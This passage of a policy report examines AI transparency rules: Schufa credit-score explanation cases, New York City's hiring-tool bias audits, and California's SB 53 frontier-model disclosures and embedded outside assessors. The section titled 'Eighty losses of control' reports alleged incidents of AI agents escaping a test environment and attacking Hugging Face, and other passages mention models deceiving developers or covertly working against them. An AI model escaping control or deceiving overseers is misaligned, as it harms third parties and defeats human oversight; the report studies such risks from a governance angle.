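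In Germany, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden applied the ruling to Schufa in November 2025. According to PPC Land, the claimant had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. Schufa had no record of missed payments, but sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. The court held that Schufa must name the data it used, say whether her neighbourhood affected her score, rank the factors by influence and explain how changes to the data would alter the score. Schufa could keep its formula, coefficients and comparison groups secret.

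This is more demanding than anything in the EU ruling, and more useful to the claimant. However, the duty to rank the factors is complicated by the fact that different methods produce different rankings. In the table above, income came first in one column and last among the reasons for refusal in the other. If the court's approach spreads, regulators will need to specify how companies should calculate the ranking, or at least require them to name their method.

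Schufa may avoid much of the difficulty by changing the model. In April 2025 it announced a new score with twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points, so that consumers can calculate their own scores. The Wiesbaden judges saw no good reason for secrecy about the old score when the company had promised to be open about the new one. A table of points is not necessarily fairer or more accurate than a complex model, but it can be explained without a disputed method.

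### Proving that a score decided anything

Most of the recent litigation is about who can claim an explanation at all. A credit agency only supplies a number, and a bank or shop makes the decision. In a 2023 case about Schufa, the Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

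German courts then split over how to prove this. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment, presumes that a company that pays for scores relies on them, and leaves it to Schufa to show otherwise. The court awarded the claimant €3,000. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* contrasts such judgments with rulings by the higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich, which dismissed claims because the claimants had not shown in detail that a score determined a particular decision.

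Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took the stricter view in June 2026. A mail-order retailer had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court found that a poor score could lead the retailer to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically, and ordered the credit agency to explain. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the order because the possibility of such a decision was not enough, and nobody had established that the retailer had made one about him.

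The strict view fits the wording of the GDPR, but it requires people to show that a score decided their case before they can learn how it was produced, and the retailer holds the evidence. CK avoided this problem only because it was clear why the operator had refused her. The cleaner whose housing application scored 78 might not avoid it, because the welfare office could say that the score only sent her file to an investigator, who then made his own decision.

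On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases against Schufa and sent them back to the court in Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that the test is whether a company's decision about a contract depends decisively on the score. Schufa owes the claimants no further information for now, but *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) adds that the ruling improved consumers' position on proof. How much this helps will depend on what the court in Dresden accepts as evidence. Requiring every company that refuses a customer to say whether a score decided the matter would be simpler, since the company already knows.

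Regulators can also act against the automated decision itself. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority barred another agency, KSV1870, from calculating and passing on a complainant's score for automated decisions without consent. The order protects the complainant more directly than an explanation would, but it covers only that person.

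Legislators could still change the rules. PayTechLaw describes a German proposal, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, that would give credit scoring its own legal basis. Such a law could settle whether agencies may produce scores automatically but leave open what they must explain. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed larger changes to the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions, but these need the approval of the EU's legislators. Article 86 of the AI Act may eventually help people whose cases involve some human judgement, because it isn't limited to fully automated decisions. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) records a further set of questions to the Court of Justice about automated credit scoring.

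## A published audit: New York City's law on hiring tools

The explanation CK asked for concerned one person, so it could not have shown whether the credit agency's system marked down women more often than men. Finding that kind of difference requires comparing results for many people. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish such a comparison for certain hiring tools. The city council passed the law in late 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law requires transparency about the hiring process and its results, so an employer can comply fully without anyone learning how the model works.

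### What employers have to do

The law covers *automated employment decision tools*, meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defines that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

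An employer that uses such a tool has three duties, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out:

- commission a bias audit from an independent auditor every year
- post a summary of the latest results "clearly and conspicuously" on a website
- notify candidates that a tool will assess them, and which qualifications and characteristics it considers

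The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires them to grant the request. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

### How the impact ratio works

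The auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its members who get through to the next stage, then divides it by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get the *impact ratio*. If 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men pass, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. When a tool gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor doesn't need access to the model for any of this, which suits employers that rent their tools from a vendor and cannot see inside them.

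The audit must report ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. A hypothetical example shows why the combined ratios matter.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 100 pass | 40 of 100 pass | 100 of 200 |
| Black | 40 of 100 pass | 60 of 100 pass | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The ratio is a perfect 1 for both sex and race, but white women and Black men pass at two thirds the rate of white men and Black women.

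A ratio means little unless the reader knows how many people it is based on. If 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but a tool that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large by chance about half the time. With 100 people in each group and the same pass rates, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The city's rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is a poor cutoff, because 1.9% of 100,000 applicants is 1,900 people, enough for a reliable rate. Wright and colleagues found that published audits left out a fifth of all ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

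Employers that use the same vendor's tool may also pool their data, provided each contributes its own. Suppose the employer that passed 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men joins a pool in which the others passed 2,352 of 4,900 women and 2,450 of 4,900 men. The pooled ratio for women is 0.95, and a reader could not tell from it that this employer's own ratio is 0.67.

### No pass mark

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring practice may discriminate and deserves investigation, usually after a complaint to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Local Law 144 requires the same calculation but sets no threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

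The law therefore relies on publication alone. The idea is that applicants will avoid employers with poor results, employers will look for fairer tools to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, and vendors will build those tools. Illinois addresses discrimination more directly. Since January 2026, it has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

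Some published material wrongly suggests that New York has a standard too. The text accompanying BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) on the bank Standard Chartered's website describes a set of hiring assessments as meeting the "required standards for fairness". The law contains no official test, but an applicant would reasonably take this to mean that the assessments had passed one.

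### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students recorded 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

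The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice emailed after someone applies. The sample consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates or take many interns, and warehouses or restaurant chains may behave differently. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the 5% figure.

Wright and colleagues explain that nobody can tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law, because the duty to audit depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool, and the employer judges that for itself. Suppose two companies rent the same software. One bases 40% of its decision on the software's score, 35% on an interview and 25% on experience, so the score counts most and the company needs an audit. The other bases 30% on the score, 40% on the interview and 30% on experience, so it doesn't. Someone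 applying to both would face the same tool and couldn't see the weights. Where a recruiter glances at the score and then makes up her own mind, even the employer may not know whether it needs an audit.

Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't treat the lack of evidence as a breach. The seven possible reasons they list for a missing document have very different legal consequences.

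| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It sends its notices by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
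| It has posted the documents where few would look | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Because cautious companies may publish audits without having to, the number of published audits is an unreliable measure of how many tools the law covers.

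Null compliance is a specification gap because the rule itself creates it, and it would remain even if every employer were honest. Wright and colleagues would close it by covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, whatever the employer does with the result. The EU's AI Act is closer to that model, and the supplier of the recruitment tool assessed for a municipality accepted that the tool was high-risk before anyone had decided how to use it. A simpler fix would be to make every large employer state publicly either that it uses no such tool or why the tool it uses is exempt. An employer that published no statement would then be breaking the law, and inspectors would have a specific claim to check when an employer did publish one.

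### Why the published results look good

The published reports may understate how much hiring software in New York differs in its results by race and sex. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But some auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work*, said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report that had ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

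The incentives also favour hiding a bad audit. An employer that hides one risks at most $547,500 a year, if the city treats the failure as one violation and charges the top rate every day. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to the EEOC and to any rejected applicant with a lawyer, and a discrimination case can cost far more. The law offers employers no protection for publishing. Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers advise clients to keep quiet, though they can't prove it from public documents.

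This makes the published ratios close to useless as a measure of the market. Suppose half of 100 audited tools have ratios below 0.8. If nine in ten employers with good results publish them, and one in ten with bad results do, the public would see 50 audits, and only five of them would show a ratio below 0.8. An applicant can still learn something from one employer's report, but not whether hiring software in general is fair.

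### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The office found the system "ineffective", DLA Piper reports.

DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their employer sells such audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP's reviewers had judged the cases without using its workbook for investigations or consulting the city's technology office,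 which could have helped.

The choice of companies is at least as serious a weakness as the missed violations. DCWP took the 32 names from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Its review could therefore find problems in published audits, but could not identify employers that had failed to publish one.

The city relied on complaints to find missing audits, and it received two in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). State auditors tested the city's 311 line by posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

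Misdirected calls can't be the main explanation for the low number of complaints, however. If three quarters of real complaints had also been misdirected, the two received would mean that people made only about eight in two years, in a city of more than eight million. A more likely reason is that rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and those who do can't tell whether the law covers it. The notice is supposed to alert them, so applicants whose employer doesn't send one are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain.

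In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's head told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and was taking an "education-first approach". In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true, but an agency that waits for complaints and inspects only volunteers would be unlikely to find such evidence.

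The agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had identified.

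Sources disagree on whether the agency could have done more under the law as written. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The Comptroller's reading seems better, since the agency reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints about them. If so, priorities and money explain much of the enforcement gap.

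### A new commissioner and new proposals

The priorities have since changed. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run DCWP. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients that the agency now has a larger budget, more staff and a research division able to handle data-heavy investigations. It also lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early concerns and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

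In May 2026, council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside DCWP. The office would have an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement. The New York City Council's *To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), Local Law 25 of that year, requires research into how automated employment tools affect employees.

More staff and a working complaint line would help with bad audits and with employers that plainly ignore the law. They would help less with null compliance, because the definition of a covered tool has not changed. An investigator who demands an employer's records may find that recruiters give the interview one point more weight than the tool's score, in which case the law does not require the employer to publish anything.

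### A market and a method

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that some government had to go first. Before it, no law specified how employers should measure bias in hiring software, and few firms offered to measure it. Within a month of the law's start date, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, five from vendors that the law doesn't cover. By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. Audit firms now compete for the work, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their company built to automate it.

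So a market for audits exists, but the method is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it leaves key terms undefined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

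The required ratios can also miss real disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona where women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. But the ratio for shortlisting was 0.76 for full-time positions and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries. A New York audit would examine the step where the tool is used, so it might catch an overall gap in shortlisting, but it would not have to break the results down by hours or pay. The law also does not require ratios for age or disability. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, which an audit under Local Law 144 could have missed.

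Job applicants, the most obvious audience for the audit reports, seem to get little from them. Wright's students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 web pages per search and often found nothing. Only 31% of the documents they identified as audit reports actually were, even though they had been trained to recognise them. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and the law doesn't even require an explanation that a lower impact ratio is worse. Employers also don't publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so a woman who understands a ratio of 0.85 still can't tell whether she would do better or worse with a person reading her CV.

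The reports are more useful to journalists, researchers and lawyers, who have used them to show how the law is failing. A central register and a standard format would help them do more, but the city provides neither.

There is some evidence that employers changed their hiring practices, though mostly by giving up the tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. A lawyer quoted in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* said some clients had also dropped AI. Dropping the tools reduces algorithmic bias by definition, but it could leave applicants worse off if employers return to hiring through alumni networks, as some of those clients feared.

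Nobody has shown that a published ratio led an employer to replace a biased tool with a fairer one or a vendor to repair its product, though this may have happened in private. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the software at all, which an employer can do without publishing the audit. If they are right, requiring audits matters more than requiring employers to publish them, and the city could get more audits by letting employers file poor results confidentially with a regulator that had the power to order changes.

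Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but drops the bias audit, as the Washington Legal Foundation explains. Employers will have to tell applicants the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of data it analyses. The law will not entitle applicants to any figures on how the tool treats women and men.

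## Safety reports and outside assessors at frontier developers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models to disclose how they handle *catastrophic risks*. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. New York's auditors can calculate impact ratios from what a hiring tool has already done to applicants, but most of the harm SB 53 covers has not happened yet, so outsiders have to judge a company's tests, safeguards and candour instead.

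### Who has to disclose what

The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10^23, so the threshold is roughly 140 times that. The heaviest duties apply to *large* frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. The table adds the timing and recipients from the text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* reproduces.

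| Duty | Who | When | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Always online, with a yearly review | The public |
| Transparency report | All, with more detail from large developers | By the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Summary of risks from models in internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
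| Report of a critical safety incident | All | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A *safety framework* is a company's own set of rules for handling severe risks. In it, the company must explain which capabilities it treats as dangerous, what safeguards they trigger, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The company must then follow the framework. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, in the transparency report. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them, and may do so in a system card.

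If employees who work on these risks report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act, their company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. These protections do not cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, who must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

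Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could check a redaction later, but ordinary readers have to rely on the company's description of it.

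SB 53 does not require outside audits. Its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them yearly, and the law firm ZwillGen lists this among the requirements that SB 53 dropped. A large developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could comply while using them very little. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

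FPF's *California’s SB 53* compared California's law with New York's RAISE Act before New York's governor had decided whether to sign it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Its requirements take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a deadline California considered in SB 1047 but dropped. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

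### Rules that companies write for themselves

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, but this duty is weak if the company promises little. In late 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the risk management group SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or what capabilities would make them pause development. The scores compare the frameworks with good practice in those industries and don't show that any company breached SB 53, which sets no maximum level of risk.

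Companies can also change their own safety frameworks. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons, so a developer could raise a threshold that its next model is about to cross, release the model, and explain the change weeks later. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that companies should honour their thresholds even if they come to think a particular crossing should not count. He accepts that they must sometimes relax a rule, because if they could never do so, they would write loose rules from the start. SB 53 could have addressed both concerns by requiring a waiting period before any relaxation took effect.

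Before the law, companies were publishing safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

SB 53 would settle only some of these cases. A three-week delay is now a breach if the model is covered and the release counts as deployment. But the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could still argue that an "experimental" public release is exempt. For a case like GPT-4.1, the law replaces the developer's opinion with the number of calculations used to train the model. This test is clearer, but usually only the developer knows the number.

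One of the first alleged breaches concerned the wording of a framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the framework linked that level to protections against a model working against its developer. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the protections only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said it did not think this model could, and that it was confident it had complied.

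OpenAI may have intended the rule to be read its way, but the wording was too ambiguous for the public to know that. SB 53 also gives companies an incentive to write vaguely. It holds them to their own wording, which no official has to approve beforehand, so writing more precisely exposes them to more legal risk.

### Eighty losses of control

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, for about two and a half days. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped their test environment. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

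According to the attorney general, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would not necessarily have required OpenAI to report these episodes, because the law treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might meet neither condition.

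A law meant to show how companies manage catastrophic risk can leave out near misses, which would be the best evidence of whether their controls work. Even reportable incidents would stay largely hidden, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information, starting in 2027.

The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, an official with subpoena power has struggled to get information that OpenAI's staff could look up.

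### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Another approach is to give a few outsiders access to the company and let them report what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

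The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the increase was due to AI. This matters for safety because a company whose AI builds better AI may have less time to test each model and correct mistakes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

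METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. That score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

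The public therefore got an estimate, a wide range and a frank account of the doubts, but not much of the evidence. Although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

This is hard to square with the word "narrow". METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That rule is narrow in that the company can't delete a conclusion because it dislikes it, but almost everything an insider sees is non-public. Deeper access may make redaction more of a problem, because assessors who see more secrets will base more of their conclusions on them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a shorter exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR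 stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

### What the private version added

METR also compared the public and confidential versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the comparison as a rare chance to see what publication leaves out. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

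The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and the company thought its central figure was more likely too high than too low. But readers learned only which side of the threshold Anthropic had placed itself on, not how close it was. Anthropic could have published the same sentence if it had estimated a speed-up of 1.2.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little basis for the second conclusion.

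METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. METR then reviewed a revised version that it expected Anthropic to publish. So an assessor with access can improve a public document even if outsiders never see all the material behind it.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

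Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce test models for deception and similar behaviour. Each organisation has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

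Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Details of the other two come from OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

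| Assessor | What it examines | What the public should get |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports covering methods, conclusions and questions it could not assess |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | One report, about released models only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, and later the monitoring systems | Findings, subject to redactions |
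| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to find problems during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but Mowshowitz reasonably compares it to contract work for OpenAI, because an assessment written mainly for the company gives little transparency to anyone else.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under the agreement it can't publish results about such models. In the complaint, the attorney general blames experimental models for the Hugging Face attack, so the public report will leave out the kind of model that has caused the most alarm. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but part of the organisation under assessment.

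Apollo's interviews with OpenAI employees are also restricted. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. The publication rule protects readers from rumour, but the rule about unapproved employees may deter the people most worth hearing, since someone with a serious complaint is unlikely to want their employer involved. Under SB 53, a safety employee can at least report certain dangers directly to the attorney general.

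Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. These are fair reasons to start small, but they don't address the complaint that Altman promised more.

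The terms are still better than some earlier ones. In a previous evaluation by METR, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, though METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed any of its conclusions. Under the new agreements, Apollo can publicly explain how redactions affect its conclusions and say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI declined.

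For now, the public has learned more from the Anthropic arrangement, because METR has published two assessments, while Transluce's pilot won't end before mid-January. METR's findings also show how a company's public and private accounts can differ. OpenAI's programme could eventually cover more, with several assessors asking different questions. Having several would also make it harder for OpenAI to choose one friendly assessor, although the company approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides each request for more access.

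### The case for secrecy

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is very strong for certain material. If testers found a series of prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, publishing the prompts would give readers the method. The public needs to know that someone competent ran the test and how the model performed, and a report can cover both without including the prompts.

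Trade secrets usually protect a company's own interests, but in this field they may also serve the public. If Anthropic has found ways to improve its models twice as fast, publishing them could help every rival do the same and leave all of them less time for safety work. A critic can accept this and still ask for results, since a rival can't copy a technique from the figure 1.97. Anthropic also let METR publish its estimate of roughly two. The need for secrecy therefore doesn't explain why the August report left out how close the company thought it was to that figure.

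Sharing confidential information with assessors also gives attackers more places to steal it from. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. One remedy is to keep the material at the developer. Transluce's staff, for example, will work in OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI provides, though this means OpenAI controls the equipment as well as the access.

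In both companies' programmes, the developer decides what to redact, and a redaction that protects a trade secret is easy to confuse with one that hides an embarrassment. An assessor can reduce this problem by reviewing the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, it had the unredacted text and considered, among other things, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for each kind of redaction. Such a review is more useful to readers than the developer's own description of what it removed, which is all that SB 53 requires.

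### Trusting the people who saw

Anyone can check a published report for errors, but a company will publish only what it can safely show its rivals, its customers and the attorney general. A few outside assessors can get much better information if the company gives them access, but everyone else then has to rely on their judgement.

The value of that judgement depends on how likely the assessor was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models pose an unacceptable risk, and an assessor who never raises false alarms then reports that the risk is low. If the assessor had a 90% chance of catching a real problem, the reader's estimate should fall to about 2%. If it had only a 50% chance, the estimate should fall to about 11%. The report could be identical in both cases, so a reader who can't see the evidence behind it has to consider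 the assessor's access, competence and independence.

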